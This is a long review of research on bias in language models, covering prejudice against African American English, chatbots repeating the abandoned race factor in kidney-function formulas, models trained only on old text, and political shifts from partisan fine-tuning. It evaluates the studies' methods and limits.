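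Corpora with stricter filters contain less African American English. Its share was 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. Outsiders can't calculate its share in the training data of the leading commercial models.

### The same message in two dialects

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested how language models judge speakers of African American English without any mention of race. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. They mainly used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up".

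The researchers put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to various next words. They could then measure how strongly the dialect was associated with a word:

association = average of ln [P(word after dialect version) / P(word after standard version)].

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after one version and 0.1% after the other, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference. Because the score depends only on the ratio, it can be high even for a word the model would rarely choose.

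The words came from a series of surveys, begun in 1933, in which Americans picked adjectives to describe ethnic groups. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives that the models associated with the dialect agreed most with those picked for African Americans in 1933, and less with each later survey. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the top five for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. But when the researchers asked the models about African Americans explicitly, the adjectives were much more favourable, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they were all positive.

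Next, the models matched each tweet's writer to an occupation. They associated the dialect most with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian, and least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In an imaginary trial for an unspecified crime, with the defendant's tweet as the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant already guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

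No court decides cases this way, and the percentages pool GPT-4 with much older and smaller models, so they can't be used to predict what a legal assistant built on a current model would recommend. But they do show that changing the wording without changing the meaning can shift a model's decision. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and garbled text, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could adequately explain the results.

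Post-training did little about this. The researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, whose training included human ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the models' adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the group was named. For the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-3.5 may differ from GPT-3 in other ways, but the result fits the usual purpose of such training. Raters can easily spot an insult to a named group, but in a single answer they can hardly notice a slightly lower estimate of somebody's intelligence prompted by grammar.

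### Retests on newer models

Two studies from 2026 found the same prejudice in newer models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both dialects. All 19 were less likely to call the African American English version professional (by 77 percentage points on average) and its author hireable (by 31 points). Sixteen rated the author as less intelligent.

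The gap in professional tone is weak evidence of prejudice by itself, because many people would also call a casual message in standard English unprofessional. The questions about the author's intelligence and hireability are a better test of prejudice, but the answers come from only 15 pairs of texts. Törnberg also composed the dialect versions from a list of known features, and such texts can differ from what speakers write.

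In a separate test, Törnberg inserted different first names into otherwise identical biographies. All 19 models were *more* likely to call a person hireable if the name was typical of Black Americans, by 3 points on average. Törnberg thinks developers may have corrected for names, which auditors often check, and overlooked dialect. A company that tested its hiring software only with names would find no disadvantage for Black applicants, or even a small advantage.

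Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused Hofmann's 2,019 pairs of tweets. They had three models, including DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of Llama 3.1, rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated one tweet at a time, they rated the African American English versions worse on nearly every trait, mostly by small to moderate amounts. When they rated both versions together, the gaps generally grew. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger. Employers who use a model to rank applicants are asking it to make this kind of comparison.

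Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the side-by-side gaps even larger. Kondapally and colleagues see this as contradicting Hofmann's finding that open prejudice had become milder. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, while the later study named a dialect. A model may have learned to describe African Americans favorably without learning to do the same for their dialect.

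The later study also tested a remedy, training Llama further to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This narrowed the gap for about half the traits and widened it for others. Neither study repeated the imaginary trials, so it is unknown whether newer models would still give harsher verdicts.

### Missing speakers or hostile portrayals

The studies of C4 show that African American English is scarce in training data, and the tests of finished models show prejudice against its speakers. These findings do not establish that the scarcity causes the prejudice. The prejudice might arise because the training data contain too little of the speakers' writing for a model to interpret it accurately. Or the data might contain enough for a model to recognise the dialect, along with plenty of text in which other people mock those who use it.

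If poor understanding were the cause, models that handle the dialect better should be less prejudiced. Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite. Larger models predicted text in African American English more accurately than smaller ones, yet they had stronger negative associations with it. More recent models can also recognise the dialect well. De Timmerman and colleagues gave excerpts from recorded interviews with African Americans to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found 98% of the passages containing the grammatical features they asked about when it reasoned before answering. (When it had to continue the conversations, it used the dialect much less than the real speakers did, which scarcity could help to explain.)

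C4's block list cannot be the whole cause either. GPT-2 had similar associations to T5, although T5 was trained on C4 and GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the prejudice comes from the content of web text, including parodies of Black speech that they call "mock ebonics". In their account, filters and human ratings remove much of the open racism, but nothing in the usual training process removes the association between a dialect and a low opinion of its speakers. This would explain why open racism declines while prejudice against the dialect remains, but they did not test it by changing the training data.

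Dodge and colleagues found a similar pattern in another form of prejudice. They put 294,000 questions to a model built on T5, each asking it to choose between people of two ethnicities, and found that it favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This suggests that a model can pick up a bias from the text around a group's name, but the evidence is a correlation for one pair of groups, chosen because they were among the most extreme in the model's answers.

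Filtering may also change the effect of hostile content, because a filter that removes what speakers write themselves leaves a larger share of imitations by outsiders. Annotators thought that 51% of the C4 pages in which they recognised the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-made, and some came from companies' social media accounts. But the block list also removed pages that annotators considered stereotyping, so it could have made the prejudice either worse or better.

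Researchers could settle this by training the same model on C4 with and without the block list, since Dodge and colleagues have published both versions, and then testing both models on the paired tweets. Training a third model with added transcripts of ordinary conversation would show whether more text from the speakers themselves helps. None of these studies trained such models.

### The case for filtering

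Developers have good reason to filter raw web text, because it contains hate speech and pornography that a model would learn to produce. Hofmann and colleagues credit filtering and human ratings with making models express much less open racism than the web does. The annotators judged a smaller proportion of the C4 pages labelled African American English to be inappropriate for a model to generate, or stereotyping, after the block list was applied than before, but the three of them agreed about stereotyping no more often than expected by chance.

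A block list is a crude filter because it deletes medical advice that mentions sex but keeps an insult with one letter replaced by an asterisk. Even after the block list was applied, the annotators judged 28.9% of the labelled pages inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyping, and many of these contained altered spellings of banned words. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using block lists at all. Stricter filtering is also risky, since Gururangan and colleagues cite research in which aggressive use of GPT-3's quality filter made models worse at their tasks. A developer could instead check what each filter would delete from each group before applying it, as the C4 audit did afterwards, and add text from speakers who would otherwise be missing.

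### Five times as many images

Collecting more data adds pages from every group, but it can also raise the rate of hateful content. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane and Prabhu, 2023) compared LAION-400M and LAION-2B, public collections of about 400 million and 2 billion web images with captions, and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger one. Filtering by the images alone also left some hateful captions in place.

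*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, a 2023 audit of the two collections and of models trained on them, found that the models labelled people in racist ways, particularly Black men, and that this got worse as the dataset grew. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a later test of 14 such models on standard portraits. Moving to the larger collection raised the probability of the label "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in some large models, but lowered it in some smaller ones.

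This comparison comes closer to a retraining experiment than anything in the research on dialect. But the larger collection was also more hateful, so the comparison can't separate the effect of quantity from that of content. The mixed results for smaller models also show that more data doesn't always mean more prejudice, though the findings do count against the hope that scale alone will remove it. More examples can help when the training data includes too little about a group, as may be the case with poor countries. But if the new examples carry the same stereotypes as the old ones, the model has even more stereotyped text to learn from.

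## Abandoned medical formulas and other outdated beliefs in chatbots

A chatbot can repeat an idea that specialists have abandoned, because much of its training data dates from when they still accepted it. This is easiest to see in medicine, where professional bodies publish dated decisions to change a formula. In 2021, US kidney specialists dropped a calculation that rated a Black patient's kidneys as healthier than a non-Black patient's with the same blood test result. Leading chatbots were still recommending it in 2023. Old beliefs do not always survive training, however. A later experiment found the old adjustment almost intact in one model and nearly absent from another.

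### A multiplier of 1.159

Doctors judge kidneys by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid they filter each minute. Measuring it directly is slow and invasive, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, a formula introduced in 2009 and known as CKD-EPI gives

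estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if he is Black.

For a 58-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4, the formula gives an estimate of 55 if he is white and 55 × 1.159 ≈ 64 if he is Black. An estimate below 60 is a standard sign of chronic kidney disease, so the same blood test could lead to a diagnosis for a white man and no action for a Black man.

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the race factor to a formula from 1999. Its developers used data from a study whose staff had assigned patients' "ethnicity", probably by looking at their skin. Black patients had more creatinine than white patients with the same measured GFR, age and sex. The developers attributed this to greater muscle mass, citing studies with poor samples, and the formula came to raise Black patients' estimates by 21%. In the larger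 dataset behind the 2009 formula, measured GFR averaged 15.9% higher in Black participants than in others with the same creatinine, age and sex, so that formula multiplies Black patients' estimates by 1.159.

That difference was in the data, but critics objected to applying it to every Black patient. Many of the Black participants came from a single American study of people with high blood pressure. That study included no diabetics, and nearly half its participants had incomes below $15,000 a year. The formula performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and the factor substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of Europeans of African ancestry.

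An overestimate of kidney function can delay a referral to a specialist or a place on the transplant list. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculates that removing the race factor would put 981,038 more Black adults below the threshold of 60. Defenders of the factor pointed out that a lower estimate can lead a doctor to give too little chemotherapy or to withhold metformin, a common diabetes drug.

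A task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology compared 26 approaches and in 2021 recommended a new formula without race for all US laboratories. Its developers removed the race factor and recalculated the other numbers because, as *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* explains, deleting the factor alone would have underestimated GFR in Black adults more severely. The new formula gives the man in the example about 58, whatever his race.

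According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests, the European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 formula, but without the factor for Black patients. A chatbot that gives this version is current in Europe but outdated in the United States.

The old race factor continued to affect patients after laboratories began to drop it. In July 2022 the US transplant network banned formulas that include race, and in January 2023 it began correcting waiting times (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit for extra waiting time, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants*. The median gain was 1.7 years, according to Epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients*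 (2026).

### Nine questions for four chatbots

*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude between May and August 2023. Four physicians wrote nine questions, some about discarded formulas and others about false beliefs that an earlier study had found among medical students. The researchers asked each chatbot every question five times, clearing the conversation in between, for 45 answers per chatbot. Two physicians checked every answer for discredited claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

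Every chatbot made such claims, but not on every topic. When asked how to calculate GFR, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes included race, whether or not the question mentioned a Black patient, and justified it with false statements about Black people's muscles. All four chatbots gave race-based answers about lung capacity only if the question mentioned race. GPT-4, for instance, put normal values for Black people 10–15% below those for white people. All four also described nonexistent differences in skin thickness between Black and white people.

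Every chatbot correctly answered no when asked whether white people have larger brains. GPT-4 also answered the question about pain thresholds correctly in all five runs, while Claude sometimes falsely claimed a biological difference.

Omiye and colleagues suggest that the models absorbed older or inaccurate material because training does not assess the quality of research. They think human raters may have corrected the answers on notorious topics such as race and genetics. Both explanations are plausible, but auditing the models' answers cannot confirm them. Five runs per question are enough to show that a chatbot can give a bad answer and that a single test might miss it, but too few to estimate how often it gives one.

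### The old factor in a model's estimates

A chatbot may recite the new formula but still estimate GFR as if the old one applied. Han, Kim and colleagues tested for this in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026). They invented 20,000 patients with random values for age, sex, creatinine and race (Black or white), and asked three models to estimate each patient's GFR. They then took an equation of the same form as the 2009 formula and fitted its numbers to the answers. The fitted multiplier for Black patients shows how much race changed a model's estimates, with 1 meaning no change.

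| | Multiplier for Black patients | What an estimate of 55 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 1.159 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 55.4 |

GPT-4's multiplier is so close to the abandoned one that the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Claude's is closer to the older formula's 1.21, although the experiment doesn't show that it came from there. Neither model was simply applying the 2009 formula, because their average estimates were well above its results for the same patients. They seem to have learned the size of the racial adjustment better than the rest of the formula.

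The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers have mostly tested newer ones for other kinds of racial bias. For *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 descriptions of imaginary American patients with 18 conditions, then compared the patients' race with published statistics. If 60% of the imaginary HIV patients were Black, against 40% of real ones, the excess would be 20 percentage points. The median excess across the conditions was 44 points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4 in an earlier study.

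These models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this did not prevent the stereotyping and may have made it worse. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the model described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group and chose the patient accordingly, without accounting for how much more prevalent it was. Choosing the typical patient every time turns a modest majority into a near-total one in the model's answers, just as always choosing the most likely continuation does. This fault differs from repeating an abandoned formula because the association between the disease and the group may be current.

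Tests of diagnosis and treatment have found smaller effects. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, GPT-5 showed no significant racial differences in accuracy when it worked from text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together showed four significant differences, but chance alone would produce about five in the 108 comparisons across the three models at the usual significance threshold. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports that a patient's stated race shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's dental recommendations slightly but consistently.

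These tests suggest that racial differences in some clinical tasks are now small. But none of them covered kidney function estimates by a 2025 or 2026 model, so they don't show whether current chatbots still use the old multiplier.

### Why a correction can lose to older text

Suppose that writers produce 1,000 texts a year about a formula. For 12 years every text includes the racial factor, and then specialists abandon it and every new text leaves it out. Two years later the corpus holds 12,000 texts with the factor and 2,000 without, so 86% still give the old version. The new version takes another ten years to become as common as the old one.

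Pretraining rewards a model for predicting each of these texts, and an article from 2012 counts as much as one from 2022. How often a claim appears does not show whether it is still accepted. Some later texts repeat the old number to explain why doctors dropped it.

A model can learn that a claim is out of date from the dates on articles and from texts that call a formula obsolete. It may then give the new formula when a question mentions the 2021 guidance, but the old one when the question mentions no date, as in "How do I calculate eGFR?"

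The timing of the corrections helps explain some of the 2023 results. OpenAI said that most of GPT-4's pretraining data ended in September 2021, the month the kidney task force published its final recommendation. The American Thoracic Society didn't publish its statement on race in lung tests until 2023. GPT-4 had therefore seen few texts that treated the kidney decision as settled, and probably none that reported the lung statement. Timing doesn't explain why all four chatbots were wrong about skin thickness, because researchers had measured it with calipers and published the result in 2000. Those errors fit the idea that a common belief can outweigh a correction that few people repeat, but confirming this would require counting both kinds of text in a model's corpus, which none of these studies did.

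### Value lock and Resnik's argument

Social attitudes also go out of date, but no professional body announces when. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues used the term "value lock" for the risk that technology built on language models will entrench older, less inclusive ways of seeing people. Social movements change how people write. As Black Lives Matter grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings more fully and improved articles on earlier ones. A model trained before these edits lacks both the later events and the fuller accounts of earlier shootings. Because retraining a large model is expensive, its developer may not update it as views change.

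*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) argues that value lock is too deep a problem for frequent retraining to fix. Three statements about nurses in the United States illustrate why. A nurse is, by definition, a healthcare worker. A nurse is likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true and is harmless to use. A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, which also happens to be true, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. All three show up in text as words that tend to occur together, so in Resnik's view a model that learns only to predict text has no basis for telling them apart.

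The kidney factor resembles the dress. The 15.9% figure was a real average in one dataset, and doctors stopped using it partly because they judged it wrong to treat race as a biological trait. The claim about skin thickness, by contrast, was false, so better evidence is enough to refute it.

Resnik defines harmful bias by comparing a model's outputs with those it would give if it lacked the information it ought not to use. Han's multiplier measures something very similar for race. (Resnik's printed formula takes the inverse of the difference between the two sets of outputs, which would give infinite bias to a model that ignored race. This looks like a slip, and the argument does not depend on it.)

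Resnik argues that post-training cannot fully solve the problem, for three reasons. Raters and the developers who instruct them have their own biases. Norms can change faster than companies release models. And developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained state, because otherwise it may lose abilities or produce gibberish. Much of what it learned in pretraining therefore remains. Resnik compares post-training to squeezing a balloon, which then bulges somewhere else. Dialect prejudice persists after post-training, which supports Resnik's argument.

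One objection is that people also write about which inferences are unfair, so a model could learn the distinction from text. Resnik admits to having no proof that models fail to learn it, but replies that a model's ability to describe the distinction is no evidence that the model applies it. This is a fair point about chatbots that have only answered direct questions, but Han's experiment avoided direct questions, and Gemini's estimates still hardly depended on race. A general-purpose language model can therefore lack a bias that other models have. Resnik's argument is more convincing as a reason to expect that some harmful biases will remain, and that developers won't know in advance which ones.

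### Correcting a model without changing the corpus

Post-training works best where someone has already identified the error. A company can write examples that use the 2021 formula and have raters reject answers that use the old one. It would have to do the same for every other abandoned practice it knew of. Any outdated belief that nobody thought to check would remain.

Further pretraining on recent text is less selective, but it does not fully bring a model up to date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on historical Polish models, cites research showing that language models, even larger ones, do worse on text written after their training data ends. In tests on eight tasks, further pretraining recovered only part of the lost performance.

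Retrieval can supply a guideline newer than the training data, but only if the system finds the right document. Bard could search the web in 2023 but still gave race-based answers. A search for a kidney formula returns pages published over many years, so the system has to check their dates, prioritize official guidance and take the patient's country into account. A developer can also connect the chatbot to a calculator that uses the current formula, so that the old one the model learned in training matters much less.

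### Models trained only on old text

Ordinary corpora mix old and new texts, which makes the effect of a text's age hard to isolate. Some researchers have instead trained models only on text from before a certain year. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on English books, newspapers, patents and court cases from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation but trained on web pages.

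The two did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic. Talkie scored lower on knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie calls a second world war unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels.

The twins' training texts differ in more than age. Software had to transcribe talkie's texts from scanned pages, which introduced errors. In a separate experiment, training on text with such errors was 30% as efficient as training on clean text, or 70% after simple corrections. Old books also cover different subjects from web pages. Levine and colleagues suspect that the transcription errors and the difference in subjects explain the rest of the gap.

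Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured more directly how well such a model keeps to its period. Their model, TypewriterLM, learned from 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. They gave it short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and calculated

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes.

The surprise score is higher when a model assigns a description a lower probability. TypewriterLM's score began to rise around 1913 and stayed higher for later events. The score for Llama 3.1, a modern model, was roughly flat across the three centuries.

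In another test, models chose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite the scenes in old-fashioned prose, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Each model did better with the kind of English it had learned from. The rewriting may also have changed how hard the scenes were, but that alone would not move the two models' scores in opposite directions.

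Modern models can't easily set aside the style and beliefs of their own period either. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that a current model still did not match the style of period prose after being shown samples of it. Further training on old texts produced imitations that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth say in *History LLMs*, without giving figures, that models they trained only on text from before a cut-off year reproduce the beliefs and moral judgments of the time more reliably.

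Keeping later text out of a historical model's training data is difficult. TypewriterLM had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, because library records can date every volume of a journal to the year the journal began. Post-training can also introduce modern habits. Levine and colleagues used Claude to rate talkie's answers, and this training led a smaller version of talkie to write in listicles, the numbered lists common on websites, even though its corpus was still entirely from before 1931.

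Post-training can also move a model in the other direction. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, from December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a modern model on outdated bird names. The model then often answered unrelated questions as if it were in the nineteenth century. For instance, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

This probably happened because the model had already learned in pretraining which words and ideas occur together in nineteenth-century texts. A general shift towards that period made all the old names and references to the telegraph more probable at once, without the model having to memorise each name. A hospital that trained a chatbot on old case notes might likewise revive outdated beliefs that the notes never mention, although the experiment did not test medicine. It also did not show that old books in an ordinary pretraining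 corpus have this effect, since Betley's examples all pointed to the same century, whereas such a corpus contains far more modern text than old.

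## Language models trained further on partisan news

Further training on partisan text tends to shift a language model's answers toward that text's side, but usually only slightly. Feng, Park and colleagues (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023) trained copies of two models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text and scored their politics before and after. They then trained some of the copies to detect hate speech and misinformation. The partisan text lowered overall accuracy by at most one percentage point on hate speech and three on misinformation, although the detectors differed in which items they got wrong.

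Unlike the studies of dialect prejudice and outdated medicine, this experiment retrained copies of each model, and the copies differed only in the added text.

### Six corpora

Feng and colleagues started with GPT-2, which continues a text, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words. Both were released in 2019, and neither had gone through the post-training that turns a model into a chatbot, so human raters' preferences can't explain their answers.

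The researchers assembled six corpora of similar size, three of news and three of Reddit posts. For news, they took the labels left, centre and right from AllSides, a website that rates the politics of American media. For Reddit, they used published lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums, and treated non-political forums as the centre. The left-leaning Reddit corpus had about 797,000 posts (roughly 35 million tokens) and the right-leaning one about 934,000 (roughly 47 million). The researchers removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, because they wanted to test whether ordinary political text could cause problems.

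### Scores on the political compass

Feng and colleagues measured political leaning with the political compass, an online test with 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed". People answer on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website uses an unpublished formula to convert the answers into an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

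RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, so the researchers had it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement". They added up the probabilities of words like "agree" and "support" and compared the sum with the total for words like "oppose". Totals of 0.6 and 0.4 counted as "agree", while a difference above 0.3, such as 0.7 against 0.3, counted as "strongly agree". GPT-2 wrote a free response to each statement ten times, and another program classified each response by whether it agreed with the statement. In a hand check of 110 responses from language models, 80 took a clear position, and the program classified 97% of those correctly.

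Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left or towards the libertarian end, and right-leaning text generally moved them the other way. The largest reported shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most of the others were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. Feng and colleagues suggest that Reddit users argue more about social issues and that news covers more economics.

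The Reddit average of 1.60 seems inconsistent with a single shift of six points, which would by itself bring the average size of the shifts across three Reddit corpora to at least 2.0. The researchers may have let shifts in opposite directions cancel out, in which case the averages understate how far a typical copy moved.

Feng and colleagues also worried that someone could build an extremely partisan model by training for longer. They trained RoBERTa on more partisan text and for more passes, but its economic score stayed near the centre and its social score never came close to either end of the scale.

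### Text from before and after Trump took office

American politics grew more polarised after Donald Trump's election in 2016, and Feng and colleagues tested whether models would reflect this. They divided each corpus at 20 January 2017, the day Trump took office, and trained separate copies of the models on the earlier and later text. Most copies trained on the later text ended up further from the centre.

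Greater polarisation is one explanation, but the later Reddit corpora were also bigger. The left-leaning corpus had about 238,000 posts from before the inauguration and 558,000 from after it, while the right-leaning one had 375,000 and 558,000. More text from the same side might have moved a model further even if the tone of the posts had not changed. Two results also went against the general pattern. RoBERTa came out more economically left-wing after training on the later right-leaning Reddit posts than on the earlier ones, and GPT-2 had a similar result with right-leaning news. The researchers speculate that the models had picked up anti-establishment feeling on the right, but an unstable test could produce the same results.

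### Different wording, different answers

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the political compass test to ten chatbots and found that the results depended heavily on how they asked the questions.

Most earlier studies had required the model to pick one of the four answers. Without that requirement, no chatbot gave a usable answer to more than about three quarters of the statements, and four of the ten never gave one. In a sample of the unusable replies, the model stressed in 95% that it could not express an opinion, and presented arguments for both sides in 63%. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when required to, its choice is poor evidence of a political leaning.

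Small changes in wording also shifted the scores. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state your opinion" instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. The combined shift was about three points, more than the distance between the website's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The two chatbots tested, GPT-3.5 and an early Mistral model, still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. When the two models wrote longer pieces, such as a blog post, they switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing with about a third of the statements and never switched from disagreeing to agreeing.

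A change in a model's political score after further training is not enough to show that the text's politics caused it, because neutral text can change the score too. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3 on four politically charged and four neutral datasets, and collected 2,693 sets of scores on the test. The social score differed significantly from the original model's in 13 of 16 cases after training on political text and in 15 of 16 after training on neutral text. The economic score differed significantly in 11 of 16 cases with either kind of text.

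These objections apply less to Feng's experiment than to most. GPT-2 gave free-form answers, and neither model had learned to decline political questions. The wording was also the same before and after training, so a phrase that always pushed answers leftward would not affect the change in scores. Most importantly, the experiment compared text from opposing sides. If training moved the scores regardless of the text's politics, the left-leaning and right-leaning corpora should have moved them in the same direction, but they generally had opposite effects. Kamal and colleagues counted how often scores changed and did not test whether text from one side moved a model towards that side.

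The general direction of the shifts therefore still holds, as does the six-point shift, which is twice as large as the one rewording produced in GPT-3.5. The many smaller shifts are weak evidence individually. Feng and colleagues did test several paraphrases and prompts, but according to Röttger and colleagues, GPT-2 was the least stable of the models they checked. The comparison of text from before and after Trump took office is also doubtful because it depends on modest score differences.

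Feng's weakest finding comes from an audit of 14 families of models as their developers had released them. BERT and related models such as RoBERTa scored as more authoritarian than the GPT models, and the researchers suggest this is because BERT learned more from old books and GPT more from the web. But they tested the BERT models by having them fill in missing words and the GPT models by having them write freely, so the difference may come from the testing method.

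*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass test as a consistent basis for large comparisons, though not as a full account of political reasoning. This defence is most convincing when the test is used to compare copies of one model under the same conditions, and much less convincing when it is used to support a claim like "this chatbot is left-wing".

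### Detecting hate speech and misinformation

In the second half of Feng's study, which doesn't depend on the questionnaire, the researchers trained five models to recognise hate speech and misinformation. The models were the original RoBERTa and the four copies trained on left-leaning or right-leaning text. For hate speech, the researchers used two collections of about 160,000 and 277,000 posts, and for misinformation, about 30,000 items from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's accuracy on each of the two kinds of item, such as hateful and harmless posts, so a detector can't score well by calling everything harmless.

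| Text added to RoBERTa | Hate speech, smaller set | Hate speech, larger set | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 90.3% | 88.8% |
| Left-leaning news | 88.8% | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.8% | 90.0% | 87.8% |
| Right-leaning news | 88.5% | 89.3% | 86.5% |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.3% | 89.9% | 86.0% |

The five detectors were almost equally good at detecting hate speech. On misinformation, those trained on right-leaning text did two to three points worse than the original. Feng and colleagues did not report this test for the copies trained on centrist text, so it is unclear how much extra training of any kind would have reduced accuracy.

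Models with similar average accuracy can make different errors, as in the audits of face classifiers. Feng and colleagues report that the left-leaning copies did better on hate speech against minorities such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning ones on hate speech against men and white people. The differences are small. Accuracy on posts about Black people ranged from 88.0% with right-leaning Reddit text to 89.9% with left-leaning news. On posts about men, right-leaning news gave the best result (86.9%) but right-leaning Reddit text gave the worst (83.7%), which does not fit the pattern well. Accuracy varied more by target group than by added text. The copy trained on left-leaning news correctly classified 91.6% of posts about Asian people and 85.6% of posts about men.

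The paper's appendix reports missed hateful posts and false alarms separately, while accuracy combines them. Each cell in the next table gives the share of hateful posts that the detector caught, followed by the share of posts it flagged that were hateful.

| Target of the post | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 84.7% / 82.4% | 87.0% / 80.8% | 85.3% / 79.2% | 87.4% / 76.4% |
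| Muslims | 85.1% / 82.0% | 86.5% / 80.9% | 85.4% / 78.5% | 89.4% / 77.8% |
| Jews | 85.5% / 82.2% | 85.0% / 81.6% | 88.1% / 80.4% | 89.0% / 78.2% |
| Christians | 74.1% / 82.2% | 74.1% / 81.7% | 81.7% / 82.4% | 79.4% / 78.3% |
| Men | 70.9% / 78.9% | 73.9% / 78.6% | 76.6% / 79.0% | 71.5% / 73.3% |
| White people | 72.2% / 80.8% | 75.9% / 75.6% | 72.6% / 80.9% | 73.0% / 82.1% |

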